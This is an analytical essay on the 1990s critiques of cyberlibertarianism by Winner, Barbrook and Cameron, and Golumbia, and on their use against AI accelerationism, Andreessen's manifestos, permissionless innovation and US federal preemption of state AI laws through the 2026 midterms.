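# Critiques of cyberlibertarianism and their use against AI deregulation and accelerationism

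## The critiques of the 1990s: Winner, and Barbrook and Cameron

Cyberlibertarianism combines enthusiasm for digital technology with radical free-market, anti-government politics. The American political theorist Langdon Winner used the term in a 1997 essay attacking this outlook. Two years earlier, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, who taught at the University of Westminster in London, had attacked much the same outlook, which they called "the Californian Ideology". Both critiques concern the early internet, but opponents of AI deregulation now borrow them, often through David Golumbia's work. Logos' *David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism* describes how he widened the term to cover anything that strips democratic governments of the power to choose their technologies.

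Winner's main target was *Cyberspace and the American Dream: A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age*, a manifesto from August 1994 that is better known by its subtitle. Dyson, Gilder and colleagues (1994) divided history into a farming wave, an industrial wave and a third wave, then beginning, in which knowledge is the main source of wealth. They expected government to shrink by perhaps half or more, and they wanted it to massively deregulate telecommunications and computing. The other famous text of the period is *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996). John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, wrote it in anger at a new US telecommunications law that threatened fines of $250,000 for indecent language on the internet. He told the world's governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather."

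The two manifestos, which people often cite together, differ on property. Barlow declared that legal concepts of property did not apply in cyberspace, and he mocked the information industries for trying to own speech. Dyson and her colleagues thought defining property rights in cyberspace was perhaps government's most urgent job.

### The Californian Ideology

Barbrook and Cameron wrote *The Californian Ideology* (1995) in response to *Wired*, the San Francisco technology magazine, not to Barlow's Declaration, which came out five months after their essay. In the introduction to a later reissue, *The Internet Revolution* (2015), Barbrook recalls Cameron thrusting a copy of *Wired* at him and complaining about English people who would never privatise the National Health Service but accepted every free-market idea the magazine published about the internet. The essay appeared in the London magazine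 *Mute* in September 1995, and a longer version followed in the journal *Science as Culture* in 1996.

Barbrook and Cameron start from how odd it was for California's free-marketeers and its counterculture to become allies. In May 1969 Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against hippies occupying a park in Berkeley, and one man died. Yet some of the hippies had read the media theorist Marshall McLuhan and concluded that electronic media would bring down both big business and big government, leaving an "electronic agora" where everyone could speak freely. On the political right, Newt Gingrich, the Republican leader of the House of Representatives, and his advisers Alvin and Heidi Toffler expected the same technology to create an electronic marketplace in which everyone could become a free trader. By the 1990s, according to Barbrook and Cameron, the Californian Ideology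 offered both futures at once, with no criticism of either.

They argue that technological determinism made this possible. Winner had defined the idea in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) as the belief that technology develops purely from an internal dynamic and then moulds society to fit. Anyone who believes this need not choose between the agora and the market, because the network will bring whichever is coming. In the Californian view, as Barbrook and Cameron describe it, political debate about the outcome is "a waste of breath".

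Barbrook and Cameron also suggest why anyone would want to believe in both. They take the term "virtual class" from the theorists Arthur Kroker and Michael Weinstein, using it for the programmers, engineers, game developers and other skilled people whom high-tech firms can't replace with machines or discipline on an assembly line. Managers instead hire them on fixed-term contracts. These workers are well paid and set their own hours, but they have no guarantee of another job. They therefore have some of the hippie's freedom and some of the trader's insecurity, and they can make sense of that life through a creed in which everybody will be "both hip and rich".

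This is the most Marxist part of the argument (the title is a play on Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology*) and also the part with the least evidence behind it. Decades later, Barbrook admitted in an interview (Schneider 2023, *Polemic Becomes Canon*) that he and Cameron had been too busy setting up a master's degree to do research in the Bay Area, and had worked from books, magazines and what they could find online. They did not ask members of the virtual class what they believed, so their account of its motives is a plausible guess.

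Barbrook and Cameron's historical argument is better supported. They point out that the British government paid for work on the Difference Engine, the nineteenth-century calculating machine, and that IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the US Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. The German army turned down Konrad Zuse, a pioneer of electronic logic, and Germany lost its chance at an early computer. California itself depended on public irrigation, public universities and decades of military orders for planes, missiles and electronics. "Americans have always had state planning," they write, "but they prefer to call it the defence budget." When Japanese firms threatened the American microchip industry, its libertarian owners joined a state-organised cartel. Governments had to a large extent built cyberspace, although Barlow would soon tell them that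 they could not build it "as though it were a public construction project".

It is less clear how much follows from this history. A libertarian could accept every item on the list and answer that the state should pay for research and then not interfere. Barbrook and Cameron need a further premise, which they supply by arguing that all technical progress is cumulative, so any entrepreneur's success is partly a collective achievement and the public keeps a stake in what happens to it. This is a claim about who deserves what, and the history makes it more attractive but doesn't prove it.

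Their best-known jibe is that the Californians said they wanted a "Jeffersonian democracy" online, though Thomas Jefferson was one of the largest slave-owners in the country. Beyond the hypocrisy, Barbrook and Cameron argued that Jefferson's freedom depended on other people's labour, and so did the freedom of the virtual class. Poorer and mostly darker-skinned Californians worked in its factories and fields and looked after its children. Telephone companies were already passing over poor inner-city districts, while *Wired* denounced calls to make the companies serve everyone.

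Jefferson filled his house at Monticello with gadgets, among them a dumb waiter that mediated his contact with the slaves who served him. Barbrook and Cameron say the search for artificial intelligence comes from the same wish for a strong and loyal servant who is nobody in particular. They object that technology can store or amplify labour but can never remove the need for humans to invent, build and maintain the machines, though they give no argument for why it never could.

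Barbrook and Cameron contrast all this with Minitel, the French online network of the 1980s. The nationalised telephone company gave away the terminals, which created enough users to sustain commercial and community services. Barbrook had seen Minitel on a visit to Paris in 1984, when his friends in London who were interested in online networks were still using bulletin boards that only enthusiasts could manage. That year Margaret Thatcher's government privatised British Telecom, which he says preferred to wire up the City's financial firms rather than build a network for everyone else.

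Minitel was democratic in that a public body had decided to build it for the whole population. It also allowed commerce, and users paid for services through premium phone lines. Barbrook and Cameron likewise wanted Europe to combine state direction, private enterprise and do-it-yourself culture. The example works well as an argument against determinism, because one working network built on a different plan shows that the Californian plan was not the only one. But it doesn't show that the French plan could have won. In Schneider's interview, Barbrook said that Minitel would have had to spread across Europe, and that getting the national telephone monopolies to work together "would have been really difficult".

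Louis Rossetto, the editor of *Wired*, replied in *Mute* the following year. Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider (2023), in *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology*, count seven published responses to the essay. Rossetto's, in which he derided an "utterly laughable Marxist/Fabian kneejerk", was the most dismissive. He argued that new technology spreads because wealthy early adopters buy it at high prices, and their money pays for the improvements that make it cheap enough for everyone. He therefore saw unequal access in 1995 as a stage on the way to general access. He also blamed Europe's lag on high taxes and wasteful state-backed projects. Minitel is hard to reconcile with the first claim, because free terminals had put ordinary French households online years before rich Californians could have subsidised anything. The facts of 1995 supported the second claim. Barbrook later conceded that the magazine's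 most convincing argument was that the internet was being built on the West Coast.

Jeffrey Kaplan's reply was quieter but did more damage. Kaplan, who described himself as a veteran of the Bay Area counterculture, objected that technological utopianism had hardly been a defining feature of it. If he was right, the essay's story of radicals who drifted into business is about the wrong people. Asked in 2023 whether the essay had got anything wrong, Barbrook told Schneider "I don't think so", and conceded only that it had left implicit how far the Soviet collapse had removed alternatives. Later in the same conversation, though, he praised the historian Fred Turner for showing that the editors of *Wired* came out of a communal movement that "was never on the left", despite its hippie rhetoric. That is close to Kaplan's point, and it corrects the 1995 essay's claim that the "anti-corporate purity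 of the New Left" lived on in the enthusiasts for virtual community.

Barbrook had also lost any faith he had in the power of critique. He thought the essay should have demolished the ideology, but "it of course just carried on". During the dot-com boom, firms offering enormous salaries kept luring students away from the degree that he and Cameron had written the essay to promote. He expected the pattern to repeat wherever a technology was new enough to attract both idealists and would-be entrepreneurs, and in 2023 he said it was happening with cryptocurrency and AI.

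### Winner on who owns cyberspace

Winner's essay, "Cyberlibertarian Myths and the Prospects for Community", appeared in 1997 in *Computers and Society*, a periodical of the main American association for computing professionals. Winner covered less ground than Barbrook and Cameron and treated his texts more carefully. He defined cyberlibertarianism, as quoted in an essay on The Living Library, as "ecstatic enthusiasm for electronically mediated forms of living" combined with radical right-wing ideas about freedom. He identified four features: technological determinism, radical individualism, free-market economics, and a promise that community and democracy will follow from the other three.

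All four are easy to find in the Magna Carta. Dyson and colleagues write that the political battle is only over the transition, "for the Third Wave will arrive". But they also warn that the new age will not deliver on its potential until it gains political dominance and repeals the old laws, which undercuts their claim that it is inevitable. They show their individualism by making a hero of the hacker who broke every rule and became a creator of wealth, and by quoting Ayn Rand on property. In economics, they prefer Joseph Schumpeter's "creative destruction", in which new products wipe out old industries, to ordinary price competition.

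They foresee "electronic neighborhoods" of people with shared interests, and they argue that this diversity will calm society, because people with different aims can trade, whereas a hundred people who all want the same brass ring may fight over it. They also quote, with approval, a forecast that most places online will be private property, with owners controlling access, so that what happens in one need not affect the others. The wider community they describe has little in common, and their account leaves out the main purpose of democracy, which is to let people who want different things settle on one rule for all of them.

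Winner thought cyberlibertarianism was least clear about power and distribution. In the passages that Fernhout (2010) quotes in *Langdon Winner's homepage essay on cyberlibertarianism*, Winner asks who stands to gain, who will lose and who gets to decide, and finds that cyberlibertarians show little concern with any of these questions. His central criticism is that they give enormous firms rights that make sense for individuals.

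Winner bases his case on one line of argument in the manifesto, which declares, "Government does not own cyberspace, the people do." He remarks that one might take this to describe a commons, where everyone has shared rights and responsibilities, but the sentence just before it explains that ownership by the people means private ownership. The private owners turn out to be cable and telephone companies. After praising competition at length, the manifesto objects to the prospect of regulators forcing the cable and phone industries to compete with each other. It argues that the two should be free to combine and calls obstructing the combination "socially elitist".

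The full text of the manifesto supports Winner's critique, in places better than the passages he quotes. Early on, Dyson and her colleagues ask whether ownership should be "public (i.e. government) or private (i.e. individuals)". That choice leaves no room for a commons and treats corporations as individuals without argument. Later, their example of victims of government confiscation is the cable operators, whose prices Washington had just capped. They give the operators' loss as "$___ billion", with the number left blank.

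Winner passes quickly over their reason for wanting the phone and cable companies to merge. The phone companies had the fibre and the cable companies had 57 million connections into homes, so together the two could give people of modest means a fast two-way network sooner than either could alone. They also argued that whoever owns a scarce channel has to decide what it carries, so abundant capacity would reduce the owner's control over content. They did not oppose all government. They wrote that a smaller state need not be a weak one, and that antitrust law should replace the regulation of prices and market entry.

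That last proposal would answer much of Winner's complaint if it held up. But the same authors acknowledged that "real issues of antitrust" arise and that no sensible framework exists for dealing with them. They still wanted Congress to repeal the existing controls on these firms immediately, delaying only implementation, before anyone had designed a replacement. Writing three years later, Winner could point to Time Warner's merger with Turner Broadcasting and Disney's with ABC, and ask what had become of the predicted collapse of large centralised structures.

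Winner placed cyberlibertarianism firmly on the political right. Gingrich and his associates had created the Progress and Freedom Foundation, which sponsored the Magna Carta, and Winner held that Gingrich's celebration of cyberspace went together with the attempt to repeal the New Deal. His first example was the abolition of the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on the likely effects of new technology. He took its closing as proof that the movement rejected any attempt to steer technology by public debate and democratic choice. His second example was a question Gingrich put to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in late 1996: why not have "expert systems and advanced computers replace 80 percent of the legal system?" Expert systems, the AI of the day, were programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Winner read the remark as part of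 a wider hope that computers would dissolve institutions Gingrich associated with the welfare state.

The examples are not equally strong. Closing the office was an act of government that removed one way for legislators to judge technologies for themselves. The question about the courts was a provocation to a friendly audience. Winner also says that the logic of cyberlibertarianism leads to anti-labour, anti-environmental and anti-public-education policies. That describes Gingrich's programme more than the manifesto, which predicted that computers would reduce air pollution by keeping people off the roads.

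### Winner's alternative and Turner's objection

Winner proposed examining particular technologies before their uses become established, rather than building a rival philosophy of cyber-communitarianism. A new use of a device starts as a practice, something people do because it is convenient. Practices that last turn into social relationships, and these harden into institutions, which provide the framework for how people live together. So even trivial-looking applications deserve early scrutiny, to judge whether the practices, relationships and institutions they are growing into are ones "we wish [to] foster" or ones to modify or oppose.

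Winner's view has something in common with the determinism he was attacking, since he too thinks that technology reshapes society, but he thinks people can intervene in the process. His test is vague about who judges and by what standard, and even sympathetic readers could disagree over its results. Fernhout agreed with much of the essay but rejected what he took to be its advice to buy locally for the sake of community, and thought that towns should just have community centres.

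In *How Digital Technology Found Utopian Ideology*, Turner objects to the method of critics including Winner and Barbrook and Cameron. Some critics, he writes, explain digital utopianism by noting that every new technology raises the same hopes. USC's *Cybernetic Utopias* (2025) mentions such hopes in the nineteenth century, when some claimed that the telegraph and the hot-air balloon might bring world peace. Other critics explain digital utopianism as the self-serving creed of a virtual class. Turner finds both explanations useful, but he thinks each declares a category, either technology or class, to be the source of the ideology without showing how anyone connected the two. In his view, critics who work this way become readers of texts who can describe the prose in *Wired* exactly but "can't say how we got here".

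This criticism is fair to Winner, though he anticipated it. He mentions the Cold War electronics industry and the former hippies of northern California as possible explanations, but leaves the matter for another occasion. The criticism is stronger against Barbrook and Cameron because they did offer an explanation.

Turner's own example is a weekend gathering in 1984 at an old army base north of San Francisco. Stewart Brand, who had published the counterculture's *Whole Earth Catalog*, and Kevin Kelly, later an editor of *Wired*, invited about 150 computer hackers. The guests argued about whether software should be free. Richard Greenblatt, an early hacker from MIT, said that source code must always be open to everyone, while Robert Woodhead would give away his tools but not his games, because "that's my soul in that product". They never settled the question, but they agreed that being a hacker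 was worth something in itself, whatever one charged for the code. The press at the time treated hackers as antisocial and possibly criminal, but the reporters who attended wrote about cultural rebels, and several repeated one guest's line about "the Woodstock of the computer elite".

So people created part of the link between the counterculture and the computer business at a gathering, with journalists watching. Brand had barely any contact with the computer industry until a publisher gave him $1.3 million for a software catalogue. Turner recommends that anyone studying the next technological ideology look for similar gatherings, first among designers and users, then in the think tanks and marketing departments that turn machines into symbols, and finally among the journalists who report on them.

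## The case for accelerating AI and leaving it largely unregulated

People who want AI built fast and under few new rules give different reasons. Effective accelerationists (e/acc) argue from physics. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues mostly from economics and from the lives that better technology could save. Adam Thierer and other policy analysts argue from the costs of regulation. Critics tend to treat these arguments as one, and there is some overlap. Andreessen, for example, lists the founders of e/acc among the "patron saints" of his second manifesto. But these people disagree about what AI is and how much law they want, so an objection that defeats one argument can fail against another.

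### Effective accelerationism

The movement began with a handful of posts in 2022. That July, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) set out its reasoning in quick point-form notes. "Beff Jezos" is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, whom the podcast Bankless introduced as a physicist, quantum researcher and founder of the AI start-up Extropic.

Verdon and bayeslord start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation. When energy flows through matter, the matter can settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing the energy and releasing it as heat. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy. Living things do this, and do more of it as they multiply, so evolution becomes a special case of the same process. They see intelligence as a faster version of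 it, because intelligence lets an organism spot the patterns that lead to resources. They extend the idea to companies and states, which they call "meta-organisms". Under capitalism these compete, and resources flow to the ones most useful to civilisation, which, they argue, makes capitalism "a form of intelligence".

Verdon and bayeslord conclude from the last step that governments should let a new technology's uses emerge through the market. They argue in the *Notes* that regulators rely on models simple enough for humans to understand, while the economy is a chaotic system that nobody fully observes. They add that information decays on its way up a hierarchy, that corruption at the top spreads to everything below, and that regulators like to reduce variety because uniform things are easier to control. In defense of variety, they cite Fisher's theorem, a result in genetics that a population's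 average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness.

Most of this is a respectable argument against central planning, and it doesn't need the physics. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* nevertheless places the thermodynamic principle at the core of the movement, so it matters whether the principle can carry the weight. The mathematics behind it is a theorem relating a process to the same process run backwards:

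$$\frac{P(\text{forward})}{P(\text{reverse})} = e^{\Delta S/k_B}$$

Here ΔS is the entropy the process produces and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore exponentially unlikely to reverse. This compares a process with its own reversal. Comparing two different futures also requires knowing how easily matter can reach each of them, which the amount of entropy doesn't determine. For example, coal in air would produce plenty of entropy by burning, but it can sit unburned for a very long time.

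Verdon and bayeslord say they want to follow the "will of the universe". Even if the physics worked, they would need a further premise to get from what is likely to what is good, and they don't argue for one. A reader commenting under the post asked what we would think of a doctor who declined to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wished to recycle her nutrients. Their argument also shares a problem with the 1994 Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age. If the outcome is coming anyway, it is hard to see why it needs a movement. And if survival is the test, a civilisation that regulates AI and outlasts its rivals has passed it, because regulators are part of the adapting system too.

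Many people would share the view in the *Notes* that life and intelligence are special and should last and spread. But someone who holds that view can still want to slow down, for fear that hurried AI could end both. The disagreement is then about how dangerous AI is, and on this Verdon and bayeslord offer very little. They say that evolution will favour higher intelligence, that unconscious "zombie" intelligence will lose out to the conscious kind, and that they have no particular allegiance to biological life. Fisher's theorem doesn't help them either. Selection improves a population because the failures die and the others carry on, which describes start-ups well enough but not an accident that hits everyone.

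Effective accelerationism's politics probably attracts people as much as its thermodynamics does. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a self-described radical libertarian welcomes the movement's "radically libertarian slant" and thinks the world could use a lot of it.

### Andreessen's two manifestos

Andreessen created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In June 2023 he published "Why AI Will Save the World", which Shin (2023) described as a 7,000-word manifesto about how the technology will vastly improve everyone's lives. Andreessen responds to the worry that AI might kill people by saying that it is code which people build, own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He thinks AI is safe because it will never be more than a tool, which is close to the opposite of Verdon's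 hope and expectation that intelligence will leave the human body behind.

The economic argument is the better one. In *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, Andreessen and Casado (2023) maintain that the free market should decide the future of AI. The reasoning comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, whom Andreessen invokes in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. Knowledge of what people need, and of what a tool can do for them, is spread across millions of people. An agency cannot collect this knowledge in advance, but a market brings it out by letting firms try things and fail. The argument is stronger for technologies with many uses, such as AI.

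That argument is about finding uses, though, and is less relevant to harm to people who never bought the product. Andreessen answers that outsiders mostly gain. In a line from his manifesto reproduced on the website AI for Less Suffering, he cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that creators of technology capture only about 2 percent of its economic value. If so, the public loses far more than investors do when a useful invention is delayed. But Nordhaus's figure is an average for past innovations across the American economy. It can't rule out great damage from a particular new technology or show which rules would prevent that damage cheaply.

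Andreessen extends his argument about delay into his most notorious claim, that any deceleration of AI will lead to deaths and that preventing the AI that would have averted them "is a form of murder". He has a serious point. If AI could deliver a drug a year sooner, slowing it down would mean that some people die in that year whom the drug would have saved. Nobody can name those people, so regulators have every reason to worry more about the patients a bad drug would kill, and that bias could well make them too slow. But this does not justify a claim about "any" deceleration, because a hasty release can also cause deaths. Those deaths count as much as the ones delay causes, so one has to estimate both, and Andreessen estimates neither. His argument also has little bearing on rules about, say, hiring software, which can be delayed without anyone dying.

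According to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, the same manifesto lists enemies, which Andreessen describes as bad ideas and not bad people. They include "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management" and the precautionary principle, which in its usual form allows regulators to act against a serious danger before science has proved it. The principle came largely out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s, where air pollution was a main concern, though Andreessen claims that its inventors wanted to stop civilian nuclear power. His view that fear of nuclear power did harm is better supported, since much of the electricity came from coal instead.

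The economist John Quiggin (2023) thought Andreessen should have used solar power as his example instead of nuclear. He pointed out that new nuclear plants had barely kept pace with closures, while the world was adding around 400 gigawatts of solar power a year, almost as much as all existing nuclear capacity. He considered solar an ideal case of creative destruction, and thought Andreessen missed it because of right-wing culture-war politics. Quiggin's example supports techno-optimism more than it supports Andreessen's argument, because solar's rise began with generous government support.

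Andreessen also has an answer to Winner's charge that enthusiasts for cyberspace hand power to giant firms. He compares AI regulation to Prohibition, which Baptists supported for moral reasons and bootleggers supported because it was good for business. In his analogy, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want licensing rules that new competitors can't afford to meet. He would let large companies, start-ups and open-source developers all build freely, so that none of them can use the state against the others. This is a good objection to licences with high fixed costs, but a poor one to rules that apply only to the few firms with the largest models. Andreessen also has a business interest in the matter, since his firm invests in AI start-ups.

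Andreessen has become a supporter of Donald Trump. In *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms*, a *New York Times* podcast episode released on 17 January 2025, Douthat (2025) asked him what had moved Silicon Valley to the right and what its right-wing faction now wanted.

### Permissionless innovation

Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a more modest case. In his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) he argued that governments should allow new technologies by default and deal with problems as they appear, unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. He would therefore accept some restrictions in advance, but he mainly wants to move the burden of proof from the inventor to the regulator.

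This is easier to accept because AI has always been subject to the law. A bank that uses a program to discriminate against borrowers breaks the same statute as one that does it by hand, and existing law also covers fraud, negligence and defective products. Thierer would find out whether these laws are enough before adding to them. But they mostly work after the harm is done, when a victim can show what happened and who did it. That is a bad way to handle irreversible harm, though it is reasonable for a bad loan decision. Making Thierer's "compelling case" about a model also requires knowing what the model can do, and the developer may be the only one who knows. A law that made developers disclose their test results would therefore fit his principle quite well.

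His allies worry most about state regulation. A developer can't easily sell one version of a general-purpose model in Texas and another in California, so the strictest state in effect sets the rules for all of them, including for people who can't vote there. Small firms, unlike large ones, can't hire lawyers to follow fifty sets of rules. In 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period", a moratorium on new AI rules while Congress worked out a national approach. The following year, President Trump wrote more bluntly in a post that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

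This argument supports a single rulebook, however strict, but people often use it to support having none. It is also hard to reconcile with e/acc. Verdon and bayeslord liked the idea of an archipelago of small "network states" with different systems of government, competing for members so that the best systems win. Fifty states trying out different AI laws are somewhat similar. One can reply that the experiment is a bad one when California's law binds developers everywhere, but that objection applies only to laws with such reach. Some state laws, such as rules on how a state's own agencies use AI, have little effect outside the state.

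Another argument for acceleration is that if American firms slow down, Chinese firms will take the lead, and the world will get its most powerful technology from an authoritarian state. Trump's foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". If the argument is right, it is a reason to avoid rules that hold back the most capable models, but not much of a reason to oppose rules on chatbots for children. It is also a strange argument for a libertarian, because Barlow told governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace, and here a government wants the technology to become stronger than other governments.

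### What the programme has won

The accelerationists' allies in the federal government have removed federal rules more easily than state ones. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. That spring the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the ban would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on 1 July. Trump signed the bill without it three days later, according to PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*.

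The administration then tried to use federal funding to influence state regulation. In the AI Action Plan later that month, its officials wrote that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, and that states with "burdensome" rules should not receive AI-related federal funds. They added that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws", but did not explain how to distinguish these from burdensome rules. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan* called this approach a soft moratorium.

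Trump went further on 11 December 2025 with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to the policy database AGORA, the order also ties states' access to federal broadband money to their compliance. But a president needs Congress or a court to override a state law, and several prominent Republicans opposed preemption. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* lists among them Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, and Senator Josh Hawley, who had helped to defeat the first moratorium.

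So the White House went back to Congress. In March 2026 it asked for a law that would override state rules imposing "undue burdens", in the words that Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quotes, and replace them with a minimally burdensome national standard. From then on the price of preemption went up:

| Proposal | What would happen to state AI laws | What Congress would put in their place |
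|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, 2025 | A ten-year ban on enforcement | Almost nothing |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Preemption of "undue burdens" | A light national standard |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three years' preemption of laws on AI development | A national framework with some oversight of advanced AI |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Preemption | A duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models |

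The June draft came from a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group found it too weak. LawAI called it a true compromise, meaning that "everyone hates it", and advised Congress to pass something similar with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the September draft, which would have given Washington the sort of veto over new technology that Andreessen opposes in his manifestos. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators might fail to introduce a bill before the November election.

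The industry had meanwhile been trying to influence who would sit in the next Congress. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), launched in August 2025 with around $100 million to support light regulation and a single set of national rules. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another of the largest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. The story about bootleggers predicts that leading AI companies will want regulation. Anthropic's support for Public First fits that prediction, but Brockman's donation to Leading the Future does not.

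Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight over a June 2026 Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, was running. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, puts the total lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

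After that, the AI networks spent more cautiously. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and the observers he spoke to thought the donors had noticed how much the public disliked data centres. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counts $250 million from crypto and AI super PACs, about $170 million of it from crypto. The AI networks spent $79 million across 68 seats, including the money for stronger safeguards. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

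Most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost, but Republicans were losing generally that year. Democrats took both the House and the Senate (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But he thinks the result will decide what happens to AI, and he expects Congress to pass a law early in 2027 with mandatory testing, federal approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption than Obernolte and Trahan proposed.

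Trump could still veto it, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Juan Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a Congress keen on heavy regulation and a president opposed to it could settle on a light-touch law that addresses the core concerns, which would be very different from the ten-year ban of 2025.

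## Golumbia's argument and its application to AI

David Golumbia taught English at Virginia Commonwealth University. He died in September 2023, before any of these fights in Congress and a month before Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Golumbia's *Cyberlibertarianism* (2024), which came out more than a year after his death, is about the internet. Most of the arguments of this kind against e/acc have come from other people.

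### From the essay to the book

Golumbia set out his case in 2013 in *Cyberlibertarians' Digital Deletion of the Left*, an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin. He began by observing that many people on the left expected computers to spread power and information more evenly, yet the left had grown weaker as computers spread. He argued that the left had adopted cyberlibertarian politics along with the machines. The timing is weak evidence for this, since unions and left-wing parties were in trouble in many countries well before the internet. His account of how those politics spread is more interesting.

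Golumbia drew on Philip Mirowski, a historian of economics, who compared the free-market movement to a set of Russian dolls. People in the innermost doll know the programme, while those in the outer ones support parts of it for their own reasons, often without understanding their connection to the centre. One of Golumbia's examples was open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Richard Stallman had started a largely non-commercial movement for "free software". Eric Raymond, a libertarian, helped to relaunch it as "open source" in a form that suited business, and people on the left went on supporting it as though it plainly belonged to the left. Golumbia also cited the campaign against the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), a copyright bill that Congress dropped in 2012. He thought the campaign looked like resistance to corporate power but had mostly helped Google against the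 companies that own films and music.

Political allies often want different things, and a bill can be bad for both Google and free speech. So Golumbia needs to show that left-wing campaigners damaged aims of their own. He argues that they did so by learning to talk about government as the enemy of democracy while hardly treating Google or Facebook as a power.

Brian Doherty replied to Golumbia in the libertarian magazine Reason, in *Lefties Contemplate the Pain of "Cyberlibertarianism"*. Doherty thought the left wanted a central authority that could manage people's choices and redistribute their income, so a decentralised network was bound to disappoint it. He listed some of what the network had produced: 3D-printed guns, gambling at home, a currency outside government control and the rise of Ron Paul, a libertarian candidate for president. He wrote that none of this was an accident, because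 the digital revolution was libertarian at heart. Doherty therefore accepts much of Golumbia's diagnosis but approves of what it describes. His argument is also technologically determinist, and later events have counted against it. DataEthics.eu's *The Internet Was Never Democratic* points out that authoritarian governments now use digital technology to suppress their populations.

Doherty's better objection was that Golumbia had accused cyberlibertarians of treating social problems as engineering problems, whereas libertarians believe in spontaneous order, which nobody engineers. This is a fair defence of Hayek but a weaker one of Guillaume Verdon, the co-founder of e/acc. In *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism*, Metcalf (2025) quotes Verdon as saying that "you can program a civilizational system" by choosing the right incentives.

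In his book, Golumbia gave a shorter definition of cyberlibertarianism as the belief that democratic governments either can't or shouldn't oversee digital technology (quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Cyberlibertarianism*, 2024). He thought cyberlibertarians switched between predicting that governments can't regulate the internet and demanding that they don't, and that the two positions were inconsistent. But someone can consistently hold both by arguing that a law will fail at its purpose and do damage in the process, as Prohibition did. Critics have to answer that argument for each law separately.

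In the passage that DataEthics.eu treats as central, Golumbia reduces the doctrine to a paradox: if mass computerisation produces freedom, then a society that wants freedom must give up every form of political power except the market. He thought words such as "open", "free" and "democratising" protected this reasoning from scrutiny because nobody wants to oppose what they describe. The doctrine's advocates sometimes demand complete privacy and sometimes complete openness, but seldom say what should happen when the two conflict. Golumbia thought it was the job of legislatures and courts to settle such conflicts.

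### A doctrine whose followers don't know they hold it

Golumbia's *Ciberlibertarismo* (2015), an article in Spanish, sums up cyberlibertarian belief in the slogan "computerization will set you free" and adds that beliefs don't have to be coherent to win adherents. In the book, he developed this into a theory that cyberlibertarianism is "syncretic" and "inchoate". It is syncretic because it claims to be beyond left and right and recruits from both, a tactic he associates with fascism. By "inchoate" he means that its leading figures "frequently refuse to wear their narrow politics on their sleeves". He adds that many of their followers don't realize they are serving the political right.

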